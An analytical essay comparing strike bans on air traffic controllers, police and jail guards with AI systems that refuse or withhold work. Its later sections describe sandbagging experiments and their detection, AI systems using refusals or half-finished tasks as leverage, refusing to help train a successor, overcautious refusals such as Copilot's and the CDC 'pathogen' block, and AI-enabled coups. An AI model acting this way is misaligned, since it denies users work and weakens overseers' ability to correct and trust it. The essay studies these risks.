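The controllers' history supports this explanation. In 1970 a sick-out by about 3,000 of them nearly stopped commercial flying, and they gained from it. In 1981 four times as many walked out, but within two days three quarters of flights were operating. The work was much the same, but the union's earlier disruptions had given airlines and the FAA a reason to prepare. Other things had also changed, including the president, so preparation may not explain the whole difference. Still, the comparison suggests that a group weakens its leverage by using it so often that the other side builds a substitute.

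The public also sided with Reagan by nearly two to one. Controllers were well paid and had turned down an offer that their leader had accepted. The evidence about opinion in 1970 is more impressionistic, but news magazines called the postal strike the "Revolt of the Good Guys", and Nixon would probably not have spoken of legitimate grievances if the cause had been unpopular. Public sympathy for strikers makes it easier for a politician to give way. It probably mattered less than whether others could cover the strikers' work, because opinion might have turned against Reagan if most flights had been grounded for a month. Instead, travellers saw the system working and blamed the union for the delays.

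Reagan's determination mattered too, because the FAA's plan made mass dismissal possible but not necessary. He could have used the substitutes to wait out the strike and then taken most controllers back, which would have avoided much of the shortage that followed. His administration was also defending an agreement that the union had signed and then abandoned. Nixon, by contrast, could settle with national union leaders who had opposed the strike from the start, and he got his postal reform in return.

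But resolve is hard to separate from capacity. Nixon also refused to negotiate under pressure, and he sent in the Army. If he had threatened to dismiss more than a quarter of the postal workforce, few people would have believed him. Standby capacity therefore seems the most important of the three explanations, with public opinion and Reagan's resolve determining how far the government went once it knew it could manage without the strikers.

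The law's penalties explain much less, since the same ban failed to deter either group. It hurt the controllers badly because the government could bear the consequences of enforcing it.

### Did 1981 change private employers?

The historian Joseph McCartin argues that the dismissals changed how private employers behaved. American law had long let them permanently replace strikers, but he says almost everyone thought this unacceptable until the president did something similar. Companies such as Phelps Dodge, Hormel and International Paper then provoked strikes and brought in replacements to force concessions. Major strikes fell from an average of about 300 a year before 1981 to 16 a year by the 2010s. Jacobin's *The Legacy of the Crushed 1981 PATCO Strike* (2021) makes the same argument more bluntly, calling the dismissals a signal of "open season" on unions.

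Some contemporary evidence supports McCartin. Donald Devine, who ran the federal personnel office under Reagan, said private executives had told him that the government's example helped them cut staff and change working practices, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. GAO found that employers hired replacements, or threatened to, in 15% of strikes in 1985 and 25% in 1989. Both figures are from after the PATCO strike, so they cannot show how much employers changed in 1981.

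In the speech that gave the controllers their deadline, Reagan distinguished government workers from private workers. He said he respected private workers' right to strike and recalled leading a strike as president of the Screen Actors Guild. The dismissals did not change the law on private strikes. Any influence they had on private employers would have been by example, which is difficult to measure.

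Unions were also weakening well before 1981. The journalist John Crudele pointed out in 1991 that their share of the workforce had fallen from 35% in 1945 to 23% in 1980, as jobs moved from manufacturing to services. Large strikes had already dropped to 187 in 1980, more than a third below McCartin's average. A deep recession followed the controllers' strike, with unemployment rising towards 11%, and workers are less willing to risk their jobs when replacements are easy to find. In those conditions, Phelps Dodge and the other companies might well have taken on their unions without Reagan's example.

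McCartin is probably right that the dismissals made permanently replacing strikers more respectable and so sped up a decline in strikes that had already begun. But the evidence does not support attributing most of the fall from 300 strikes to 16 to the dismissals. McCartin also calculates that hourly wages would have been $10 higher by 2021 if they had kept pace with productivity since 1981. That figure is the whole gap between pay and productivity over 40 years, and the PATCO strike can account for only an unknown part of it.

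## Slowdowns, sick-outs and other ways to withhold effort

The air traffic controllers who lost their jobs in 1981 had walked out openly, so the government knew whom to dismiss. Workers can avoid that risk by staying on the job and doing less. If enough of them do this, they may keep most of their leverage under a strike ban, in a different form.

In a go-slow, staff work more slowly than usual. In a work-to-rule, they strictly follow every regulation, including those people normally skip to get things done. In a sick-out, many healthy staff call in sick at the same time. The ILO digest treats all three as strikes when air traffic controllers use them, on the grounds that they may endanger people just as much. They could be more dangerous than an announced strike, because a sick-out comes without warning and a go-slow takes place while aircraft are in the air.

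Bans on slowdowns and sick-outs are hard to enforce. A manager can seldom prove that an air traffic controller who calls in sick is well, and disciplining staff for working to rule means punishing them for following the employer's own instructions.

### A ban that left leverage in place

Ontario's jail guards could not legally strike in 1989, and arbitrators settled their pay when negotiations failed. *Behavioural Determinants of Public Sector Illegal Strikes* (Hebdon, 1998) describes how the guards, angry about overcrowding, short staffing and their pay, began a work-to-rule across the province that summer. On 8 August, 82 of the 88 guards due to work at Toronto's jail called in sick.

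In October two officers at a detention centre in Hamilton suffered breakdowns while trying to control 80 prisoners transferred from Toronto. Within days, guards were taking action at 45 of the province's 51 institutions, by the union's count. Some locked inmates in their cells, some called in sick and others worked strictly to standing orders. A court declared all of this an illegal strike, but the union's president refused to comply. Serious negotiations began the next day and produced an agreement in ten hours. By December the government had announced a new 272-bed centre and 115 extra staff positions.

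Under arbitration, the guards' pay rises since 1979 had been far above the average for the rest of the public service, except in one year of wage controls. Hebdon blames the arbitration process itself. A union that can strike has to ask its members which demands they would lose wages for, and members who vote on a strike have to consider what they can win. Ontario's guards did not vote on arbitration awards, so they went on expecting the same pay as the provincial police. The law also barred the union from negotiating early retirement, so no arbitrator could have settled the guards' demand for it.

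Hebdon chose this dispute and three others because they were prominent, so they show that a ban can fail in this way but not how often it does.

### Police work after a lost arbitration

Mas looked for a less visible response among New Jersey's police, who could not strike. He matched 383 final-offer arbitration rulings on police pay in 255 cities with monthly FBI figures on crimes solved by arrest, and compared the year before each ruling with the year after. To account for statewide trends, he also used data from 197 cities that had never gone to arbitration.

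The comparison is fairly convincing because the cities where police won and those where they lost had similar crime rates and similar numbers of solved crimes beforehand. Afterwards, police who had won solved about six more crimes a month per 100,000 residents than before, and police who had lost solved about ten fewer. The gap of roughly 16 was 12% of the average. It took about four months to become clear and lasted about a year.

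Officers seem to have eased off on some crimes but not others. The gap was large for assault, robbery and property crime, but Mas found no change for murder or rape. In a smaller set of 40 rulings, people arrested after a police win were also 7.6 percentage points more likely to go to jail than people arrested after a loss. Most of that difference remained when Mas compared people facing the same charges. Officers who had lost may have collected less evidence or passed less of it to prosecutors.

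The size of the pay rise made no detectable difference. The drop depended on how far the rise fell short of what the union had asked for, and Mas could explain it even better by estimating what the union had reason to expect. A force that received 5% when it was likely to get 7% would reduce its effort more than one that received 5% after making a demand it had no real chance of winning. This fits the Ontario guards, whose awards were generous but never matched the pay they had in mind.

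Every ruling was either a win or a loss, so Mas cannot tell how much of the gap comes from resentment among losers and how much from extra effort by winners. He found no sign that the number of officers had changed, but they may have worked less overtime. Reported crime rose by about 5.5% after police losses, but the estimates were too imprecise to distinguish this from the change after police wins. More importantly for strike bans, Mas did not compare these forces with any that were free to strike, so the officers who withheld effort under a ban might have done the same without one.

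The officers probably gained no leverage either. The award was already binding, so working less could only help them in the next negotiation, and only if the city noticed. In a town of 21,000, the average in the study, the gap comes to about three solved crimes a month, which a mayor could easily put down to bad luck. Mas calculates that a typical town could have prevented about 154 reported crimes by meeting the union's demand, at a cost of at most $75,000 over two years. That is less than $500 per crime, compared with more than $5,000 per crime prevented by hiring more officers. He suggests that either the extra crimes were minor or city managers did not realise how much harm would follow from a defeat for the police. If they did not realise, the public suffered more crime and the union gained nothing.

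During New York's police slowdown of 1997, officers in a contract dispute wrote far fewer tickets of every kind, but arrests for serious crimes held steady or rose, according to Chandrasekher (2016) in *The Effect of Police Slowdowns on Crime*. Minor disorder increased, while larceny and assault were the only serious crimes to rise, and they rose minimally. Chandrasekher suggests that a union seeking a pay rise may want to keep the public on its side, which would limit the harm it is willing to cause.

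The city's officers slowed down again for about seven weeks in late 2014 and early 2015, this time during a political conflict with protesters and the mayor over Eric Garner's death in a police chokehold. Complaints of major crime fell (*In New York, major crime complaints fell when cops took a break*, Los Angeles Times, 2017). People may have reported fewer crimes to the police. But if crime really fell, the officers weakened their own case by showing that the city could do without some of their work.

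### More grievances where strikes are illegal

Workers who cannot strike can also file grievances, which are formal complaints that the employer has broken the existing contract. An arbitrator decides those that the two sides cannot settle. *Tradeoffs among Expressions of Industrial Conflict* (Hebdon and Stern, 1998) used data on more than 9,000 bargaining units, or groups of workers who negotiate together, in Ontario in 1988. Within health care and within provincial government services, units that could not strike took significantly more grievances to arbitration than units that could, especially grievances about economic issues, as one would expect if pay disputes were resurfacing as grievances.

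Comparing units within the same sector removes some obvious differences between them. But the data cover only one year, so they cannot show whether grievances rose when a group lost the right to strike. Governments also tend to ban strikes where the work is most urgent, and urgent work may produce more complaints even without a ban.

Grievances also do much less harm than strikes. They take up managers' time and cost money, but a nurse who files one still comes to work. Most governments would consider a strike ban a success if its worst effect were to turn strikes into grievances.

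Later research suggests it may do worse. *Regulating Conflict in Public Sector Labour Relations* (Hebdon and Mazerolle, 2003) cites similar findings on grievances among American municipal workers. It also cites a 2003 study by Hebdon and Stern in which arbitration laws did not reduce strikes or other job actions, such as sick-outs, slowdowns and unofficial walkouts. Job actions were more common in states that used final-offer arbitration.

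This seems to conflict with the finding that police departments with compulsory arbitration had fewer strikes. The conflict may be partly because the studies count different things. Hebdon and Mazerolle accept that other researchers have found strike bans effective against strikes, especially when combined with arbitration, but object that those researchers treat strikes as the only form of conflict. Still, job actions were rare among New York's police and firefighters, which suggests that strike bans don't always redirect conflict into other forms, though the state would not have recorded a quiet decline in arrests like New Jersey's. Much of the evidence that bans redirect conflict comes from Hebdon and his co-authors, so independent studies would be valuable.

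### Unpaid controllers in 2025

When the US government shut down on 1 October 2025, air traffic controllers, who are barred from striking, had to keep working without pay until it reopened. Within a week, more of them were calling in sick.

Michigan Public (2025) reported that twelve FAA facilities were short of staff on Monday 6 October and about six more on Tuesday. Fischler's *Air traffic control staffing steady, but stress during shutdown worries DOT* reported that the FAA listed none by noon on Wednesday. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, called the overall increase slight but said that some facilities had lost about half their controllers. Travel Weekly's *ATC sick calls since government shutdown* noted that he did not say which ones or how often.

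Duffy blamed financial strain and said some controllers were thinking of calling in sick to drive for Uber, which would be a sign of hardship rather than protest. But one of four controllers interviewed for NPR's *Air traffic controllers warn of 'tipping point' as U.S. government shutdown drags* (2025) thought some colleagues were staying home because they were fed up and wanted a holiday weekend with their children. Staff shortages, compulsory overtime and stagnant pay had lowered morale well before the shutdown.

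Sick calls rose before the first payday that the shutdown affected, so the absent controllers had not yet missed a pay cheque. They may already have been looking for other income because they expected to miss one, so the timing does not settle why they were absent.

There is better evidence against an organised sick-out. Duffy said the absences were not concentrated at any one airport or facility (Good Morning America, 2025), and they came and went from day to day. The controllers' union also urged its members to stay on duty, according to *US Shutdown Sparks Air Traffic Control Staffing Crisis* (2025), an article by the travel software company AltexSoft. The record does not show how many absent controllers were ill, short of money or protesting, and some were probably more than one of these.

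The absences affected passengers, whatever the reasons for them. Many facilities were so short of controllers that a few absences could disrupt flights, according to WHYY's *Government shutdown continues to add to stress on air traffic controllers*. Nationwide delays rose to 6,158 on one Thursday, up from around 4,000 per day earlier in the week, though not all were due to staffing. The FAA slowed traffic to keep it safe when staff were absent, so the absences mostly caused delays rather than the danger that the ILO had in mind.

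Absences can also put pressure on politicians without anyone making a demand. The 35-day shutdown of 2018–19 ended on the day controllers' absences surged in Jacksonville and the Washington area. Other pressures had built up by then, so the absences may only have hastened the end. In 2025 Duffy threatened to dismiss controllers who were not dedicated to the job. Reagan could carry out a similar threat because he had substitutes ready, but an agency that struggles to cover a few sick days cannot dismiss many people.

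### Covert underperformance by AI systems

A rule that forbids an AI system from refusing work could leave a similar gap. The system might accept every task but do some of them worse than it could, while appearing to try. AI researchers usually call this sandbagging. They worry about it mainly because a system could pass a safety test by hiding a dangerous ability.

Experiments show that language models can underperform on purpose. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming by AI, describes two of them. In one, researchers told a model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. It did so, although it readily gave the right answers under other instructions. In the other, researchers told a model that its goal was to advance mathematics, and that nobody would deploy it if it got more than half the answers right. It scored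 lower than it did without that warning, and explicitly mentioned the need to underperform in its written reasoning. The first model was following an instruction to answer wrongly, while the second was pursuing a goal the researchers had given it, which doing well would have defeated.

Underperformance is harder to detect than to produce. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that neuropsychologists use to identify patients who exaggerate their symptoms. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing will get about 25% right by guessing. Someone who scores well below that must know many of the answers and be avoiding them.

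Checking for scores below chance did not catch small language models that researchers had told to underperform. In the pilot study in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), scores did not fall significantly below chance in any of 12 test conditions. One model tended to choose answers by their position in the list instead of avoiding the correct ones. That habit might itself help detect deliberate underperformance, but larger models may behave differently.

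*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest between two teams. One trained several models, some of them to underperform, and the other could not reliably identify which those were. Further training brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been hiding ability. An employer has no equivalent way to get full effort from a resentful police force.

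None of these experiments compared a model trained never to refuse with one that was free to refuse, so they can't show whether such a rule causes covert underperformance. It is only conjecture that an AI system would resent the rule as New Jersey's officers seem to have resented losing. Those officers had expected a larger pay rise and cared about not getting it, and nobody has shown that an AI system feels that kind of disappointment.

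A system may also withhold effort without resentment. If its training penalises both refusing and giving harmful help, it might avoid both penalties by meeting a harmful request with a poor answer that looks sincere. This is also a conjecture, but it requires only conflicting pressures, like those in the mathematics experiment. After an open refusal, the user would at least know to look for help elsewhere.

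Hidden underperformance does not win concessions directly, because nobody knows that a concession is wanted. It could still make people more dependent on a system. Suppose a grid operator asks its AI system to train engineers to run the network by hand, and the system does this badly. The operator would then have a worse fallback than it believed, and might not find out until it needed the engineers.

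Mas could detect the drop in police work because he could compare it with hundreds of other rulings and cities. An operator that runs many copies of one AI system may have no such comparison, since all the copies could underperform in the same way. The operator would need to give some of the same work to people or to an independently built system and compare the results.

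## When an AI system refuses and when it bargains

When an AI system openly declines a task, its operator may not know whether it objects to the task or is holding out for a concession, because it could give the same short answer in either case. Unions usually announce what they want, so people seldom mistake a pay strike for a moral objection, but an AI system might never state a demand.

### Five ways to decline

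Suppose an AI system runs a regional power grid, and the interior minister orders it to cut off districts where people are protesting peacefully. The system declines but keeps the grid running. This is a conscientious refusal, because no demand comes with it. The minister cannot change the answer by offering the system something, so the refusal gives it power over this one act but no leverage to gain anything else. An observer could check this by giving copies of the system the same order with some details changed. The answer might reasonably change if the power lines had become a fire hazard, but it should not change if the minister offered more computing power. The check fails if the system behaves differently when it suspects a test.

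Now suppose the system will not schedule tomorrow's supply until the operator cancels a plan to install a backup. This conditional refusal gives the system the same leverage as ambulance crews whom nobody can replace. But a condition is not always a sign of bargaining. A surgeon who won't operate until someone sterilises the instruments also sets a condition, and meeting it removes the reason for refusing. Cancelling the backup would not make tomorrow's schedule any safer. An observer who finds a demand in the system's messages therefore needs to ask whether it has anything to do with the task. Unstated demands are harder to spot. If the system became unavailable whenever the operator discussed a backup, an observer would need a long record of refusals to see the pattern.

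Copies of an AI system can normally cover for each other, but not if many refuse at once. If one of 200 copies answering emergency calls declines to work, the others can take its calls, but if all 200 decline, nobody answers. This would give the copies enormous leverage if they made a demand, and callers would get no help even if they made none.

When 82 of 88 guards missed work at Toronto's jail, it was reasonable to assume that they had agreed to do so. But copies of one AI system might all refuse without any contact, because they share the same training. To check for this, an observer could give the same request to copies that cannot communicate. Suppose these isolated copies refuse 5% of the time. If ten connected copies then all refuse, the odds of this happening by chance are 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, so something must link them. The link might only be an alarming news story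 that all ten had read, so the isolated copies need the same information. Messages and shared files would help show whether the connected copies had made a plan. If the isolated copies also refuse every time, the connected copies could all have refused without one.

Abandoning a task midway can do more harm than never starting it. Suppose a hospital asks an AI system to move its patient records to a new database, and the system stops after moving half of them. Before the work began, the hospital could have kept using its old database. If that fallback was worth 40 in the bargaining formula, the system could have won 30 of the 100 points at stake by demanding a concession. If the half-finished move lowers the fallback to −60, the system could win 80. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

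Reviewers could use logs to check what the system knew at the start and whether it left the records usable. If it already had its objection at the start, it should have raised it then. But stopping partway is sometimes right. If a system is halfway through compiling a list of addresses and discovers that its user plans to attack the people who live there, it should not finish the list.

Finally, an AI system might refuse to help change or replace itself. For example, the grid system might decline an operator's request to write training examples for its successor. The system may demand nothing in return, and the operator can pay people to write the examples instead. But the refusal makes it harder for the operator to improve its fallback, which protects whatever leverage the system already has.

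AI researchers call a system corrigible if it stays open to correction and shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates an influential definition that Nate Soares and colleagues proposed in 2015. Under that definition, a corrigible system must, among other things, shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and not try to press the button itself. The last condition rules out a strike in which the system switches itself off. Declining to write training examples does not clearly break any of these conditions.

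The useful check here is whether people can finish the change without the system's help. This may become harder as developers hand more of the training to AI systems, and declining to help will then come closer to blocking the change. Developers could keep a second system that almost never refuses, under tight control, and use it to modify the first, but the second system would also almost always obey anyone else who got hold of it.

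### People who may refuse but not strike

The law already lets some workers refuse particular acts while forbidding them to stop work. German police officers are *Beamte* and may not strike. Section 36 of Germany's Civil Servants Status Act makes them personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. An officer who doubts that an order is lawful must raise the matter with a superior and, if the superior insists, with the next superior up. If the second superior confirms the order, the officer must carry it out and is no longer responsible for it. The officer does not have to obey if the act would violate human dignity or if the officer can recognise it as an offence.

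Under the Council of Europe's European Code of Police Ethics (2001), police must likewise refrain from carrying out clearly illegal orders and must report them, and they should be able to do so without fear of punishment.

An officer can refuse an order only if it is clearly unlawful. In 1958 an Israeli military court tried border policemen who had shot villagers returning home during a curfew the villagers had not heard about. The court described a manifestly unlawful order as one over which illegality flies like a black flag. An officer who merely thinks an order unwise, or who has a clever legal argument against it, has to obey.

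This kind of refusal gives police hardly any leverage. An officer who refuses to beat a prisoner must still go on patrol the next morning, and cannot offer to beat the prisoner in return for a pay rise.

Medical conscience rules rest on personal belief, so they need different limits. Section 4 of Britain's Abortion Act 1967 lets health workers decline to take part in abortions, except where treatment is necessary to save the woman's life or prevent grave permanent injury. In court, the objector must prove that the objection is one of conscience.

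The UK Supreme Court read this exemption narrowly in 2014. Two Catholic midwives who coordinated a labour ward in Glasgow did not want to delegate, supervise or support the care of abortion patients. The Court held that the exemption covers only hands-on participation. It also observed that health workers who object generally have to refer the patient to a colleague who does not share the objection.

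A referral is useless if no willing colleague is available. In Italy, doctors can register in advance as conscientious objectors to abortion, and roughly two thirds of gynaecologists have done so. Hospitals must still provide lawful abortions, but in 2013 the European Committee of Social Rights found that some had too few willing staff, so women had to travel to other hospitals or abroad. The doctors had made no demands and did not need to coordinate. Copies of one AI system that shared an objection could have much the same effect, except that all of them might refuse.

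The police rule looks like the better model for AI because an observer can check whether a refused order was lawful. A refusal based on personal belief depends on sincerity, which is hard to establish in a doctor and probably harder in an AI system. The medical rules still offer two useful limits, which are that a doctor can't refuse in an emergency and must otherwise hand the case to someone else.

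### Refusal as a check on seizures of power

Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants who could refuse to obey, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups*. The paper considers what would happen if AI systems surpassed the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. A leader with such systems could do without many of the people who might have refused. The main argument for letting the systems refuse is that if they obeyed every order, an old obstacle to tyranny would disappear.

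South Korea's brief period of martial law in December 2024 shows how human reluctance can obstruct a leader's orders. When the Constitutional Court removed the president the following April, it said the National Assembly had been able to reject the decree quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. Machines that followed the same orders efficiently might have kept lawmakers out of the building.

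Some of what the soldiers did was closer to slow, half-hearted work than to open refusal. Soldiers have good reason to disguise disobedience, since they can go to prison for it. An AI system doesn't face prison, so the case for letting it refuse openly does not extend to letting it underperform in secret.

Plotters could retrain or replace a system that refuses to help them. This is a serious weakness, because Davidson and colleagues name the leaders of advanced AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to stage such a coup. The head of an AI project might be able to train the refusals away or give the system a secret loyalty that nobody else can detect. Refusal is therefore a better safeguard against people who can only use a system than against people who can alter it. Even so, retraining takes time, and a delay of a few days can matter a great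 deal in a coup. Retraining may also require help from engineers, who can refuse too or warn others.

A discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong raised another argument for refusal. One participant argued that people who seized power with AI would probably make it very easy for misaligned systems, those with harmful aims of their own, to take that power. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems and could not easily use other people to control them. If this is right, a system that refuses to join a coup also helps to prevent a takeover by AI.

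### When everyone depends on the refuser

The opposing argument is that a system everyone needs exercises power over people by refusing, even if it demands nothing in return. If a legislature relied on one AI system to draft its bills, and the system declined to draft any bill that cut a certain tax, elected members would find that tax much harder to cut and might stop proposing the cut.

*Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes a small version of this problem. Microsoft's Copilot declined to summarise two public documents about the use of AI in the war in Gaza (an article in the online magazine *+972* and a think-tank report). It cited blocked content, and declined again when El Touny repeated the request later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok provided summaries, so the refusal did El Touny little harm. But El Touny asks what would happen to people whose country or employer gave them access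 only to Copilot.

This is one person's experience with one subject, and El Touny attributes the refusal to a block set by the developer. El Touny also distinguishes requests a model *should not* fulfil from requests it *cannot*, which would help an observer. An operator can test a claim of inability by giving the system similar work on a harmless subject.

The comparison with soldiers has another flaw, because soldiers judge an order separately. Suppose each of 100 officers has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a lawful order. On average five will refuse, and the other 95 can do the work. If 100 copies of one AI system share a single judgment with the same error rate, the average is still five refusals, but there is a 5% chance that every copy refuses and nobody does the work. Shared judgment also makes the system a weaker check on tyranny. If it fails to recognise an unlawful order, every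 copy will carry it out, whereas among 100 officers somebody would probably object.

Supporters of refusal can answer most of these objections with three safeguards. The systems could refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, governments could use systems that different developers had built independently, and people could stand by to take over. The opponents' best response is that competent plotters would avoid manifestly unlawful orders by dividing a coup into tasks that look ordinary, such as drawing up duty rosters or redirecting fuel. Some countries also allow martial law in a real emergency, and a system that sees only a small part of an operation may be unable to tell an emergency from a pretext. A right to refuse that was narrow enough to stop the system from second-guessing lawful governments would therefore miss many plots.

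The narrow right seems safer for services such as power and hospitals while substitutes are scarce, because a mistaken refusal there can kill people immediately and the police rule already covers the worst orders.

It also matters who the substitutes are. Standby capacity protects a hospital when its AI system refuses for a bad reason, but a plotter can also use it to get around a justified refusal. If the substitute is another AI system that obeys every order, the first system's refusal won't stop the plotter. If the substitutes are police officers or engineers, the plotter still has to persuade them. This is a reason to keep people trained for work that involves force or detention, even where a machine would be a cheaper backup.

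### What OpenAI's rules allow

OpenAI has mostly chosen narrow refusals. It describes how its GPT models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec, first released in May 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants the models to pursue autonomously. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people. It wants the models to follow a "chain of command" instead, in which OpenAI's rules come before developers' instructions, and developers' before users'.

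The hard rules, which developers and users cannot override, are mostly prohibitions. Most of the rest are guidelines that developers and users can override, according to an earlier OpenAI announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan, and it breaks the rules if it first insists on an ethical justification.

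OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wanted models to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The most detailed comparison of the old and new versions is *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The revised version still has red lines against using the models for purposes such as mass-casualty weapons, terrorism, persecution and mass surveillance. Several of these would cover orders a would-be dictator might give. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the red lines unchanged.

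Where no red line applies, the model should warn people about a bad decision and then let them make it. In a new example, a user who once asked GPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse now asks for a chocolate cake. GPT should ask whether the user means to make an exception, because placing the order at once would ignore the earlier request and flatly refusing would apply it too strictly.

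The most important change for the power to withhold help is a new principle on human oversight, which nobody can override in a conversation. GPT must remain corrigible and cooperate when people with the proper authority monitor, correct, replace or shut down the system, and it must pause or stop work when they tell it to. OpenAI also forbids it to obstruct correction or evade monitoring, even indirectly, and extends the principle to human control of future models. If GPT disagrees with a decision, it should raise the concern through proper channels where they exist. According to 日本時事新聞, the August version had already told GPT not to make escaping shutdown a goal, but it had no separate principle on cooperating with oversight.

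These rules treat the five acts quite differently. GPT can refuse to help with persecution, but a refusal to help replace itself would conflict with its duty to cooperate. So would a demand for a concession in return for accepting shutdown. Withholding ordinary work to win a concession would presumably break the chain of command, since GPT has no authority to add demands of its own. (A developer might instruct it to withhold work, which raises the separate problem of a company's leverage.)

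The rules on abandoning a task are less direct. GPT needs specific permission for side effects that would seriously harm others, and a half-finished transfer of hospital records could easily do that. But OpenAI has moved this rule from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. An authorised order to stop takes priority either way, so anyone who gives one partway through a task needs to know what state the work is in.

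OpenAI also wants GPT to treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a test, because safety measurements mean little if a model behaves differently in testing and in use. Tests that vary the details of an order also depend on the model behaving the same way in both. Mowshowitz wonders why the rule mentions only *side* effects and suggests it should cover all effects.

The oversight principle resembles the German police procedure, in which an officer objects through superiors and then obeys, unless the order crosses a clear line. However, a police force can dismiss an officer who refuses but cannot change the officer's conscience, whereas GPT has to cooperate with people who want to change its behaviour. A plotter who controls the training could therefore order the company to remove the refusals that block the plot.

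OpenAI guards against this by having GPT's judgment give way only to *legitimate* decisions by those responsible for governing it. But someone has to decide which decisions are legitimate. If GPT decides, it regains much of the discretion that the principle was meant to take away, and if it accepts anyone with the right credentials, it will obey a plotter who has them. If outside inspectors could see each major change to the model and who had ordered it, there would be less need to rely on GPT to judge legitimacy.

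When OpenAI published the revised Model Spec, it acknowledged that its models do not yet fully follow it (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In March it had given several reasons, including that training can lag behind the text and that models sometimes learn the right behaviour for the wrong reasons, then act differently in unfamiliar situations. The second problem is especially worrying for refusals during a coup, which would be a very unfamiliar situation. OpenAI has released test scenarios to measure how well its models comply. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases.

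Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers in several parts of the world have begun to publish similar documents, but they found little independent guidance on how to write them. A hospital that keeps a second company's AI system as a backup should use these documents to compare the two systems' rules, because systems that refuse the same requests cannot cover for each other on those requests.

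## When the company behind an AI system can withhold it

A rule that prohibited Claude or GPT from withholding work would bind only the model. The company that trains the model could still refuse to supply the next version or attach conditions to it. The cloud company that runs the model could close a customer's account, and a government could order either company to stop. In each case, a hospital would lose the service even if the model followed the rule.

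### Who can stop the service

The US military's use of Claude shows how these powers can be divided. Since March 2025, the Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War, has used special versions called Claude Gov on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic cannot see what the department asks these models, or alter them or shut them down after delivery. It can still decide how to train each version and whether to supply another.

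Many other customers use a model on servers the developer controls, so the developer can cut them off at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that the company had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

The company hosting a system can also withhold it. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls in bulk.

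Even when the model itself refuses a request, the cause may lie with the developer. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. The Internet Governance Project, a research group, attributes the refusals to a block on the word "pathogen", which public health staff can hardly avoid using. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A no-strike rule for the model might have prevented those refusals, but it would not have affected the much larger dispute that followed.

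### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. They had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on those two uses.

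Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons unsupervised, and that AI made lawful surveillance far more intrusive than legislators had expected. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements without a warrant, and AI could combine these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it wanted one. The department's negotiator, Emil Michael, complained that at a December meeting Anthropic had expected officials to call in real time for permission to make an exception. That would have given the company a say in individual operations, and so much more power than a fixed rule would. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy.

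On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and repeated the offer of a smooth handover.

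The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the military and others six months to phase it out, and threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but that Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. The following day, the military used Claude in its attack on Iran, according to the Internet Governance Project.

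Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude well before the six months were up. The government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models within about a week. The sudden stoppages in this dispute therefore came from the customer. They looked more like a lockout than a strike because the two sides were still bargaining, even though the president said the break was permanent. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close".

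### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California district court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from 2010 | Supply chain security law of 2018 |
| Who poses a risk | An adversary who might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function |
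| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Notice before the decision | Necessary, as nothing was urgent | Unnecessary, given the need for speed |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

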